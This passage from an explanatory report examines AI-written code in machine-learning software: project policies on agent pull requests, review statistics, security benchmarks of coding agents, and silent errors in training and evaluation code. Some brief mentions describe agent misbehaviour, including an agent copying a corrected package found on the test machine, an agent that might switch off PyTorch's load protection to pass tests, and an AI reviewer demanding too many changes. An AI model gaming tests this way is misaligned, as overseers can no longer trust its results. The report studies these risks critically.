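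Yang's *mergedog* (2026), released a few weeks before the playbook, raises a similar question about when human checking ends. This small program guides an outside contributor's pull request through CI after a reviewer has approved it. With the help of a language model, it starts the CI tests, works out whether failures are real, and fixes simple ones. A person then gives the command to merge. This saves maintainers tedious work, but it lets a model edit code after the reviewer has read it. If the person giving the command doesn't look at the last edits, nobody has reviewed them. The program itself is entirely AI-written, in the casual style known as vibe coding.

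By 30 October, PyTorch's developer blog had published no newer playbook. In its latest post on AI agents, Yang set out when a problem should block a pull request and when it can wait, because he had found Claude too quick to demand changes when reviewing code. A reviewer that objects too often takes up maintainers' time, and they may start to ignore its warnings.

### Disclosure and responsibility elsewhere

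Other projects that underlie machine learning systems have written stricter rules. They include vLLM, a serving engine; llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers; and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers.

| Project | When to disclose AI use | What the contributor must do | Agents acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Whenever a pull request includes AI-generated code | Review every changed line and test the behaviour from end to end | Not accepted |
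| llama.cpp | When AI contributed meaningfully | Explain and debug the code without AI help, and maintain it afterwards | Told to stay away |
| LLVM | When tools generated a substantial part | Read everything before asking for a review, and answer questions about it | Banned, with one exception |

All three projects hold contributors responsible for the code they submit, whatever tool produced it. They differ more on what AI may do. vLLM allows agents to write the code if a person checks it, and limits contributors without write access to six open pull requests. A copy of vLLM's repository includes instructions for agents to search for existing work on the same problem, and a warning that breaking the rules can lead to an automatic ban.

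An earlier version of llama.cpp's instructions barred agents from writing code for contributors. The revised version still requires a person to write most of a contribution, but it allows AI to write code for a solution the contributor has already designed. Contributors may not use AI to write pull request descriptions or answer reviewers, and an agent must not submit anything for its user. Before helping, the agent should ask questions to check whether the user understands the problem.

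These rules restrain agents through an instruction file, the same kind of file that attackers used against Codex. The file should stop some careless submissions, although a user can delete it or tell the agent to ignore it.

LLVM forbids any agent that acts in its online spaces without human approval, and names Claude's GitHub agent as an example. The one exception is a bot that maintains some of the project's build files. LLVM also bans AI from fixing the easy bugs it sets aside for beginners, because those exist to teach people. PyTorch recommends Claude's GitHub agent to reviewers who have questions.

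Disclosure helps reviewers decide what to look for and helps maintainers find related changes if a model turns out to make a particular mistake. LLVM says it wants labels to help reviewers, not to record which code came from AI. An attacker can leave the label off. Yang's playbook has no disclosure rule and relies on people reading the code.

### Should projects ban agents' contributions?

Much of the case for a ban concerns reviewers' time. Under LLVM's rule, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. People who submit code they haven't read shift that work onto maintainers, which LLVM calls an "extractive contribution". Before language models, even a poor patch was evidence that someone had made an effort and might become a regular contributor, but an agent's patch is much weaker evidence of that.

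Hugging Face says that a contributor who runs an agent and forwards the result is only a middleman, and that the reviewers could have run the agent themselves. In that case, they would also have known which tool they were using and what they had told it to do.

Some projects have gone further. Godot's *contribution policy 2026* (2026) announced that the game engine would require people to write all substantial code themselves and new contributors to get permission before adding features. Latent Space reports that tldraw, a drawing tool, and Flue, a framework for building agents, have stopped accepting outside pull requests. Outsiders can still report problems and suggest ideas, and the maintainers use their own agents to write the code. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal, expects large open-source projects to do the same.

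Closing a project to outside code would have kept out Jia Tan's first patches. But outsiders can still mislead agents that read their bug reports. Closing the project also makes new maintainers harder to find. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, acknowledges that a project with a shrinking team has a problem when its members go on holiday. Collin faced an extreme version of this problem before Jia Tan arrived.

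The Debian project debated a ban in the summer of 2026. In the statements collected in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), supporters argued that:

- the copyright status of AI-written work is too uncertain for a distribution that demands clear licences
- models mix packaging conventions from different years, and a beginner cannot spot the errors
- newcomers who rely on AI do not learn enough to replace the volunteers who leave
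- AI companies have overloaded free software websites while collecting training data

Opponents replied that many volunteers already used these tools and that a ban would be unenforceable. They preferred to hold contributors responsible for the result. Supporters of the ban accepted that enforcement would be hard and described their proposal as a statement of intent that they trusted members to follow.

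The proposed ban needed three votes in favour for every one against, but received 144 in favour and 257 against. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors are expected to understand, review and test whatever they submit, and are encouraged but not required to disclose AI use. In a direct comparison, voters preferred the winning proposal, 203 to 148, over a version that asked people to disclose substantial AI use. The ban would not have covered software that Debian takes from other projects, so AI-written code in PyTorch could still have reached Debian's users.

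A ban on agent-written pull requests helps security if honest contributors obey it, because reviewers then have fewer changes to read and can read each more carefully. But it would also reject useful fixes, and it gives little protection against dishonest contributors, who can submit an agent's work as their own. A limit on open pull requests, like vLLM's, removes some of the same reviewing load without requiring anyone to work out who wrote the code.

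### AI-written code inside companies

Companies face the same shortage of reviewers. *RADAR at Meta* reported in August 2026 that lines of code per developer at Meta had risen by 105.9% in a year, with agents accounting for more than 80% of the increase. These figures imply that agents wrote at least 41% of all new code, if they wrote all the lines credited to them. Over the same year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, while reviewers had no more time than before.

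According to Latent Space, Vercel said that four weeks after it put a team of agents to work on its AI SDK, an open-source toolkit, the agents wrote 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged. A pull request may contain one line or thousands, so Vercel's percentage is not comparable to Meta's. Neither figure measures how much of the code a person read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a mid-sized software company's internal records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

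AI was probably not responsible for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and accounted for other causes by comparing them with developers at the company whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The company encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

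Review changed even more than output:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share without human review also rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased about ninefold. When people did review, they approved without comment more often than before. The records don't show whether these reviewers read the code carefully or only glanced at it.

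### Why reverts are a poor measure of security

Despite these changes, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

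Reverts are especially uninformative about security, because someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it. People soon notice a crash, but a missing check on who may open a file doesn't affect legitimate users, so it may last until an attacker or a researcher looks for it. Freund noticed the xz backdoor only because of its side effects. With fewer people reading the code, a company may also find fewer of its mistakes and so revert fewer changes.

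The calculation counts reverts as a share of all pull requests, so a rapid increase in new work can hide an increase in reverts. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold, while all pull requests had risen 1.8-fold. The measure also doesn't connect each revert to the change it undid, so it cannot show whether AI-written code was reverted more or less often than human-written code. Developers who discover a vulnerability may also fix it with a new change instead of reverting the original one, particularly if other code depends on the original change.

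Finally, a count of reverts gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a company merges 10,000 pull requests and reverts 200, most of them for minor faults. If it also reverted five others for serious security holes, the revert rate would rise only from 2% to 2.05%, even though any one of those holes might have given an attacker the company's credentials.

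## Security flaws measured in AI-written code

A count of reverts includes only faults that somebody noticed. To measure security more directly, some researchers give models fixed tasks and attack the resulting code. Others collect pull requests that agents submitted to real projects and scan them for flaws. The flaw rates they report range from under 2% to well over half, mostly because the studies measure different things.

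### Set tasks that invite a mistake

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool, in situations where a careless completion would create a known type of flaw. About 40% of the results were vulnerable, according to Xie's *VibeGuard* (2026). The answers averaged about 20 lines, and the researchers did not check whether they worked. This weakens the test, because code that does nothing can pass as secure. Newer benchmarks count an answer as a success only if it both works and resists attack.

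BaxBench (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) tests how well models write the server side of small web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming toolkits. Security experts wrote attacks for each application, and an answer counts as insecure if any attack on the running program succeeds. Each successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but the attacks can miss other flaws, so the scores are an upper limit on security. In early 2025 the best model produced working and secure code for about 35% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs.

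SusVibes, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, starts from mistakes that programmers really made. The researchers built and scored each of its 186 tasks as follows:

1. They found a change to an open-source Python project that fixed a security flaw and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix and removed the flawed feature.
3. They asked an agent to write the feature, using a description that did not mention the flaw.
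4. They ran the project's ordinary tests and then the security tests.

Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent program, passed the ordinary tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the ordinary and the security tests on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. In one task it rewrote a password check for the web toolkit Django. Its version responded immediately if an account had no usable password, instead of taking the usual time. An attacker could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames exist. The function still gave the right answer for every login, so it passed the ordinary tests.

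*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers seven programming languages. Its 450 tasks come from 150 real flaws, each used three times, with the agent writing a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Many of the security tests Wu and colleagues first collected only examined the text of the code, and an agent could pass some by adding a comment. Five security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

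In October 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest security score, but it avoided only about 12% of the 150 flaws in all three versions of the corresponding task.

### The newest results

The security company Endor Labs runs an expanded version of SusVibes on new models. It tells agents to follow good security practice but does not say what the flaw is. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives these scores:

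| Model and agent program | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Models are improving quickly. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code scored 45.3% for working code and 6.1% for code that was both working and secure, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. About 13% of its working solutions were secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1 in September. Even so, more than half of the Fable 5.1 solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the flaw.

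Small differences in the table mean little because Endor Labs puts the uncertainty of each score at 2 to 3 percentage points. The coding tool used with a model can make a larger difference. Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code but 29% in the Cursor editor in a later Endor Labs run.

Memory also complicates the results, because the tasks come from public projects and a model may have seen the correct fix in training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Opus 5 beats Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% when the scores include solutions that Endor Labs judged to be memorised, but Fable 5.1 leads by 37.4% to 32.4% when they are excluded. The evidence of memorisation includes long comments that match the original fix word for word. Some agents also found the answer on the machine. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 finding an installed copy of the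 corrected package in the project's test environment and copying the code exactly.

Memorization can also make AI-written code less secure. Wu and colleagues had experts examine 20 failed attempts by each model. The experts found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including its flaw.

Simply asking for secure code greatly improves some models' results. Wu and colleagues retested four models after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its score for working code fell by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's security score barely changed. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid, and its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, though their original instructions had already included a general reminder about security. Asking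 for secure code takes little effort and is worth doing, but the models still failed most of the tasks.

### Common flaws in plain words

The models in Wu and colleagues' tests did best at avoiding memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, with 34% of attempts producing working and secure code. A careful programmer adds the necessary check without thinking about attackers. The models did worst when security depended on an unstated rule, such as which data a reply may reveal. Only 0.7% of those attempts succeeded, and the reminder hardly helped.

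Compagna gives an example from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Its error log could contain private information, but the original code let anyone on the network read it without logging in. Fable 5.1 detected that the simplest way to serve the file would skip the login check, and it was the only model on Endor Labs' list to solve the task securely.

Many flaws involve file paths. Suppose an evaluation tool saves results in a folder called `results`, under a name that the user chooses:

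`open("results/" + name, "w")`

This works for `monday.txt`, but two dots mean "the folder above", so the name `../settings.txt` makes the program overwrite a settings file outside `results`. Programmers call this flaw path traversal. A safe version works out the full path first and refuses to write if it is outside `results`.

Unsafe loading of data files is less obvious. YAML, a text format often used for settings, lets a file specify what kind of object the loader should create, and creating some objects can run code. A safe loader accepts only plain values such as text, numbers and lists. In Python's most common YAML package, the choice may come down to one word:

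`yaml.unsafe_load(file)` or `yaml.safe_load(file)`

Wu and colleagues describe a similar case in Java, in which the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a data import feature. Kimi K3 used the unsafe default loader and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 ordinary tests but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader for the same task and passed all the tests.

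This matters for machine learning because people routinely download model files from strangers. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any function. Opening a malicious model file can therefore run an attacker's code before anyone has used the model.

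Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has blocked most such instructions by default. Another format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and their labels. But some older model files no longer load under PyTorch's default, and an agent told to fix the error could switch the protection off. The model would then load correctly, and the usual tests would pass.

A badly written search pattern can also let one short message keep a server busy for a long time. For example, a program might search for one or more groups of the letter "a", each of any length, followed by a "b". If the text is 30 copies of "a" with no "b", there are 2²⁹ ways to divide it into groups, or about 537 million, and some search tools try them all before reporting no match. Searching for a single run of "a" followed by "b" matches the same text and avoids the problem.

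### Scans of agents' pull requests

Much of the evidence from real projects comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Most date from 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of them and that a single project received 8,913. An average over the subset therefore depends heavily on one agent and a few busy projects.

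*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used a keyword search to find 1,047 pull requests that might concern security, and a language model narrowed these to 675 based on their titles and descriptions. The researchers ran Semgrep, which scans code for patterns associated with known flaws, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the new version triggered at least one new alert.

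Six types of flaw made up about 80% of the 853 alerts. Slow text-matching patterns were the most common at 36%, followed by unsafe system commands at 13% and path traversal at 10%. However, 289 of the 306 alerts about slow patterns came from at most 15 Copilot pull requests, all of which maintainers rejected. Path traversal was more widespread, with at least 57 of its 87 alerts in merged work from three agents.

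The scanner's alerts had little connection with maintainers' decisions. The paper's figures imply that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%) had new alerts. Reviewers may have missed real flaws or correctly judged that many alerts were harmless. Rabbi and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flagged code.

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 "silent" pull requests to Python projects, which closed without any comments or discussion but may still have had a description from the agent. Codex wrote 4,557 of them. The researchers ran Semgrep on the whole project before and after each change and found that 98.53% of the pull requests caused no net change in the number of alerts.

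A net count can miss new flaws, because a pull request that removes one flaw and adds another leaves the total unchanged. Hasan and colleagues also looked at which types of alert appeared and disappeared, and often found that the same type did both at the same rate. They consider this a coincidence, but the agents may have moved or rewritten flawed code, so that the old alert disappeared and the same flaw triggered a new one.

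The 15.4% and the remaining 1.47% come from the same collection and scanner. The 15.4% covers security work in many languages and includes every pull request with a new alert, while the 1.47% covers all kinds of silent changes in Python and includes only those that altered the total.

### How cautiously people reviewed them

Siddiq and colleagues used their own keyword list, read all 2,598 matches, and kept the 1,293 that were about security. The other half were false matches, often because words like "patch" and "token" have other meanings.

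Maintainers merged 61.5% of the closed security pull requests and 77.3% of the others. The median time to a decision was 3.9 hours for security work and about 7 minutes for everything else. Reviewers also left more than twice as many comments on security work. This looks like caution about security, but most of the difference in merge rates disappears when the researchers compare pull requests with descriptions of similar length, their measure of size:

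| Length of description | Security work merged | Other work merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three quarters of the security pull requests had long descriptions. If maintainers had merged security pull requests at the same rate as other pull requests with descriptions of the same length, they would have merged about 66% of them. Accounting for description length narrows the gap in merge rates from 15.8 to 4.6 percentage points.

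A rejection is also weak evidence of a flaw. Rabbi and colleagues found that, of the rejected pull requests in their sample, 39% were closed without explanation, 12% because of inactivity, and only 10.5% for introducing bugs or breaking existing features.

### Do people write safer code?

Neither SusVibes nor Wu and colleagues' benchmark shows how AI agents compare with human programmers. Zhao and colleagues chose each SusVibes task because a programmer had got it wrong, so the original programmers would score zero. An agent that avoids 37% of these mistakes does better than they did, but other programmers might have avoided many of them too. BaxBench used human-written solutions to refine its attacks but did not publish a score for people.

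Siddiq and colleagues have a human baseline only for review. They found 634 security pull requests by people in projects that had also received agents' security work. Maintainers merged 79.2% of those 634, compared with 83.5% of people's other pull requests, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. The gap for agents was 15.8 points, so the researchers conclude that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security work. However, they did not adjust for the length of the pull requests. When we adjust the agents' gap for length, it is about the same as the unadjusted gap for people.

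Agents' security work still fared worse overall than people's, but the researchers did not match the two groups' tasks, so agents may have received different jobs or attempted larger changes. The researchers also did not scan either group's code for flaws.

Xie cites a report by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, which found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the ratio was 2.74. Such ratios are hard to interpret unless people and agents did similar work. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give both the same feature requests and run the same attacks on the resulting code.

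### What scanners miss

Scanners are fast and can cover thousands of projects, but Vero and colleagues rejected them for BaxBench because they raise false alarms and miss entire types of flaw. A scanner such as Semgrep can recognise a risky command in code. A missing rule about who may read a file is much harder to detect, because the right rule depends on what the file is for. Agents struggle most with such rules, so a clean scan is weak evidence that an agent got them right.

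Some mistakes lie outside the program's code. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code inside an npm package. Xie traces the leak to packaging settings that did not exclude a debugging file. Ordinary code scanners do not check which files end up in the published package.

Attack tests can also miss flaws, because they cover only the ones their writers thought of. They can be too strict as well. Zhao and colleagues had to revise some security tests that would have rejected safe solutions simply for differing from the original fix.

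### Why the rates differ so much

A benchmark and a scanner can give very different failure rates for the same agent, and both can be correct. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 pull requests, of which 50 involve code where a security mistake is easy to make. The agent makes a security mistake in 30 of those 50 and in none of the others. A benchmark built from the 50 difficult cases would report a failure rate of 60%. A scanner that detects a third of the flaws would flag 10 of the 1,000 pull requests, or 1%.

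In real projects, the person using an agent may also correct a flaw before submitting the work, or never submit a failed attempt, whereas a benchmark counts every attempt without human correction. The AIDev studies cover agents from 2025, while the newest benchmark scores come from models released in 2026.

A low average flaw rate understates the risk for projects that handle passwords or open untrusted files, because a much larger share of their pull requests will involve the difficult cases. For these projects, the benchmark rates are a better guide to how closely maintainers should read the code.

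## VibeTensor and silent errors in training and evaluation code

Security benchmarks test whether an attacker can exploit a program, but silent errors in training and evaluation code can do harm without an attacker. Some occurred during the development of VibeTensor, a deep learning system that NVIDIA researchers released in January 2026. Coding agents wrote all of its code.

### A framework written without line-by-line review

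Like PyTorch, VibeTensor stores arrays of numbers, calculates with them, manages GPU memory, and computes gradients, which a training program uses to adjust each of a model's parameters. It has a Python interface and an experimental JavaScript one.

*VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that people set the goals and priorities over about two months but did not review individual changes or run the tests. The agents wrote, compiled and tested each change, compared some of the results with PyTorch's, and kept the changes that passed. Several agents also reviewed the code for missing cases and unsafe patterns. Under PyTorch's playbook, unreviewed code like this would stay out of the main repository.

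The release contains about 202,000 lines, not counting blank lines and other people's code:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Core system | 63,543 |
| GPU kernels | 55,882 |
| Tests | 53,955 |
| Plugins and the Python and JavaScript layers | 28,526 |

The agents also wrote the tests, usually after finding a failure. An agent that misunderstands what a function should do can repeat the mistake in its test, so passing that test is weaker evidence of correctness than passing an independent one. Comparisons with PyTorch largely avoid this problem, but the agents made them only for selected operations.

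Xu and colleagues then trained three small models with both systems: one to reverse sequences, one to classify small images, and one to write in the style of Shakespeare. In each case, the error fell much as it did with PyTorch. On NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, VibeTensor took about three times as long as PyTorch to train the sequence model and nearly six times as long to train the image and text models. The runs are good evidence that VibeTensor's main parts work together, but they used only some of its features and would not reveal a fault that made a model slightly worse.

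VibeTensor lacks many of PyTorch's operations. Its parts also sometimes work badly together even when each is reasonable on its own, a problem Xu and colleagues call the "Frankenstein" effect. For example, a lock that stops two gradient calculations from running at once prevents some errors but can leave fast GPU kernels waiting for work. The researchers advise against using VibeTensor in production because agent-written code can contain subtle errors and security flaws.

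### The training run that diverged

Xu and colleagues describe four problems that came up during development. Two were obvious. One kernel crashed because it received too many parameters, and another failed to compile because it requested too much of the GPU's fast memory.

A less obvious fault was in an attention kernel, which ran but returned wrong numbers. Attention determines how much weight a language model gives to each earlier piece of text. It turns scores into weights using powers of the number *e*, but GPU code often uses powers of 2, which are faster to compute, and scales the scores to compensate. The agents' code got this kind of scaling wrong. Suppose two pieces of text have scores of 2 and 0. The correct weights are about 88% and 12%, but code that used powers of 2 without scaling the scores would give 80% and 20%, which are plausible weights and would not cause a crash. A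 comparison with a reference version revealed the error.

The most instructive problem was a training run that went well for many steps before its error began to rise. The cause was a mistake in gradient accumulation, in which a program adds up gradients from several calculations before adjusting the model. The program keeps the running total in a buffer, a reserved piece of memory that has to start at zero, but the agents' code had not set it to zero.

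Suppose two calculations contribute gradients of 0.2 and 0.3. If the buffer happens to contain zero, the total is 0.5, which is correct. If it still contains 0.7 from an earlier calculation, the total is 1.2, and the program adjusts the model too much.

*Racer* (2026), a study of bugs in GPU kernels, notes that a short test can pass because unused GPU memory often contains zeros. VibeTensor also reuses memory it has finished with, which is faster than requesting new memory each time. As training continues, a buffer is more likely to occupy memory that held other numbers. These leftover numbers cause a wrong adjustment to the model, and the program calculates the next gradients from the altered model, so the damage can build up. A test that runs one operation once in a fresh program ends before any of this happens.

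The agents fixed the fault by clearing the buffers and added tests that train for several steps. They had an obvious symptom to work from, but if the leftover numbers had been very small, training might have finished normally and produced a slightly worse model.

### Silent errors in PyTorch

Established frameworks contain silent errors too. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, rewrites a model's calculations as faster code that should give the same results. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, or 19%, the compiler had silently produced wrong results. Only crashes were more common, with 58 cases.

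The researchers then searched two years of public reports about the compiler. They narrowed 2,542 reports by hand to 116 silent errors that developers had confirmed and explained:

| Where the fault was | Errors | What typically went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operations into faster code | 44 | The new code mishandled unusual settings or extreme values |
| Managing memory | 39 | The compiler lost track of which arrays shared memory, or how their numbers were arranged |
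| Recording the model's steps | 23 | The compiler left out a step or reused an outdated recording |
| Elsewhere | 10 | Rounding, compiler settings or faults in other software |

In one case, a model was supposed to return the next number in a list each time it ran. Over six runs it should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. A test that ran the model only four times would have missed the error. Another compiler error stopped OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

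Li and colleagues also checked whether five automatic testing tools could find 77 of these errors. Together the tools found 26. They missed all 15 errors in how the compiler recorded a model's steps, partly because they typically run a compiled model once and compare its output with the uncompiled version. The researchers built their own tool, which uses a language model to rewrite PyTorch's existing tests to resemble the conditions behind past errors. It found 23 new silent errors. PyTorch's developers confirmed them all and marked 14 as high priority.

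In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also started from past mistakes, but looked for them across PyTorch. Their tool, TransFuzz, takes a known bug and finds functions that do similar jobs. A language model then writes a test for the same mistake in each function, including a rule for recognising a wrong result. TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs, 30 of which would have been missed by comparing CPU and GPU results. The researchers counted seven misleading messages and one slowdown among the 31, so the total overstates how many could corrupt a model.

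A language model can also look for bugs by reading the code. In *Rise From The Ashes*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models check whether parts of PyTorch written in different programming languages make the same assumptions about the data they exchange. In one known bug, a function's Python description required its inputs to have certain dimensions, but the C++ code never checked the dimensions. The method found 31 new bugs, not all of them silent, and the testing tools used for comparison missed 30 of them. PyTorch has accepted 20 of the researchers' corrections.

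None of these researchers attribute the bugs to AI, and most of the evidence suggests that people wrote them. At least 23 of the silent bugs that TransFuzz found had been in PyTorch for more than three years, so they probably predate today's coding agents. The studies are evidence that expert review and extensive testing leave many silent errors in place, but they don't show whether agents make more of these errors than people do.

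### Wrong scores from evaluation code

Faults in evaluation code have also changed published scores. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code. The researcher Nicholas Carlini told the benchmark's creators that the grader was rejecting valid answers. They checked the grader's decisions by hand, marked eight more tasks as correct, and removed one that was impossible because its data was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

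Some of the errors came from how the grader allowed for small differences. The creators had run each paper's code three times and used the spread of the results to set a range of acceptable answers. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that were off by a tiny rounding error. Other errors came from ambiguous questions for which the grader accepted only one interpretation. The creators had not noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored about 20% when they built the benchmark, and most of the answers marked wrong were actually wrong.

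A fault can also raise scores. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that the model completes half the time. On 3 March 2026 it corrected an error that had affected these estimates. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR does not say who found the error or how.

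METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is:

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The code chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. It also mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the available tasks, a flatter curve usually takes longer to fall to 50%. If a model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, its time horizon is 16 hours with a steepness of 1 and about 22.6 hours with a steepness of 0.8.

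METR says its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so nobody would have spotted a 20% overestimate from the published results alone.

In another case, a 3,700-line evaluation program recorded every failed script as a success. *Position* (2026) traces the fault to two parts of the program, written in different languages, that interpreted the same message differently. The two parts passed their tests, both separately and together, and the output looked normal. The developers discovered the fault only when they examined the stored records in detail.

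The HELM library has also had grading problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports severe ones in HELM's version of GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The researchers asked a language model to compare questions, official answers and several models' responses, and had experts review its judgements. When the model flagged a question as faulty, it was right 98% of the time. This figure does not measure how many faulty questions the model missed.

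As with the PyTorch bugs, none of these accounts blame AI-written code.

### Checks for numerical code

The most common check runs new code and a trusted reference version on the same inputs. The results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Programmers therefore accept a result if:

|result − reference| ≤ *a* + *r* × |reference|

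Here *a* is a fixed allowance and *r* is an allowance proportional to the correct value. If both are 0.01 and the correct value is 100, a result can be wrong by about 1% and still pass. If the correct value is 0.001, a result of 0.011 passes, although it is 11 times the correct value.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) found that benchmarks for AI-written kernels typically allow errors 10 to 1,000 times larger than the kernels' measured rounding error. The benchmarks also test each kernel on arrays of only one size, so a kernel that fails on other sizes can pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two kernels that passed one benchmark without doing the required calculation, because the correct values were so small that the kernels' wrong outputs fell within the allowed error.

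Tightening the allowance helps but causes more false alarms about harmless rounding. Some checks need no allowance, such as checking that a kernel that should give the same answer every time does so. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) recommends several such checks, and warns that any comparison is only as good as its reference. If PyTorch has a bug and VibeTensor's agents copy its behaviour, the two will agree and the comparison will miss the bug.

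Production code has the same weaknesses. *Racer* found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 established libraries, even though nearly all GPU kernels come with comparison tests. It analyses whether two kernels compute the same function, instead of comparing their results on sample inputs.

Long training tests cover faults that appear only when a program reuses memory or repeats a calculation, such as the VibeTensor buffer error. But they are expensive, and random variation between runs can hide a small loss of quality. If the final error normally has a standard deviation of 0.5% between runs and a bug raises it by 0.2%, a developer would need about 100 runs of the old code and 100 of the new to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs might be affordable for a tiny model, but not for a large one.

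Known-answer tests suit evaluation code better. The developer gives the grader responses that should pass and others that should fail, including empty replies, refusals and crashed scripts, and checks the scores. This would have caught a fault in TauBench, another test of AI agents, whose grader counted empty responses as successes. A test would have caught the error described in *Position* only if it ran a failing script through the whole program and checked the final record.

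Developers can test statistical code the same way, for example by simulating a model with a time horizon of ten hours and checking whether the analysis code recovers that number. Such a test would probably have exposed METR's mistake, provided the simulated model was strong enough for the penalty to matter.

Known-answer tests miss cases that nobody thought to include. For example, CORE-Bench's creators did not expect agents to solve some tasks by a different, equally valid method. Someone therefore also has to read a sample of real answers, and do so again when stronger models arrive. METR already does part of this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, several people review runs in which a model may have cheated and correct the scores where necessary. But they review individual runs, so they could not have found an error in the curve fitted to those runs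 afterwards.

### Why small wrong numbers go unnoticed

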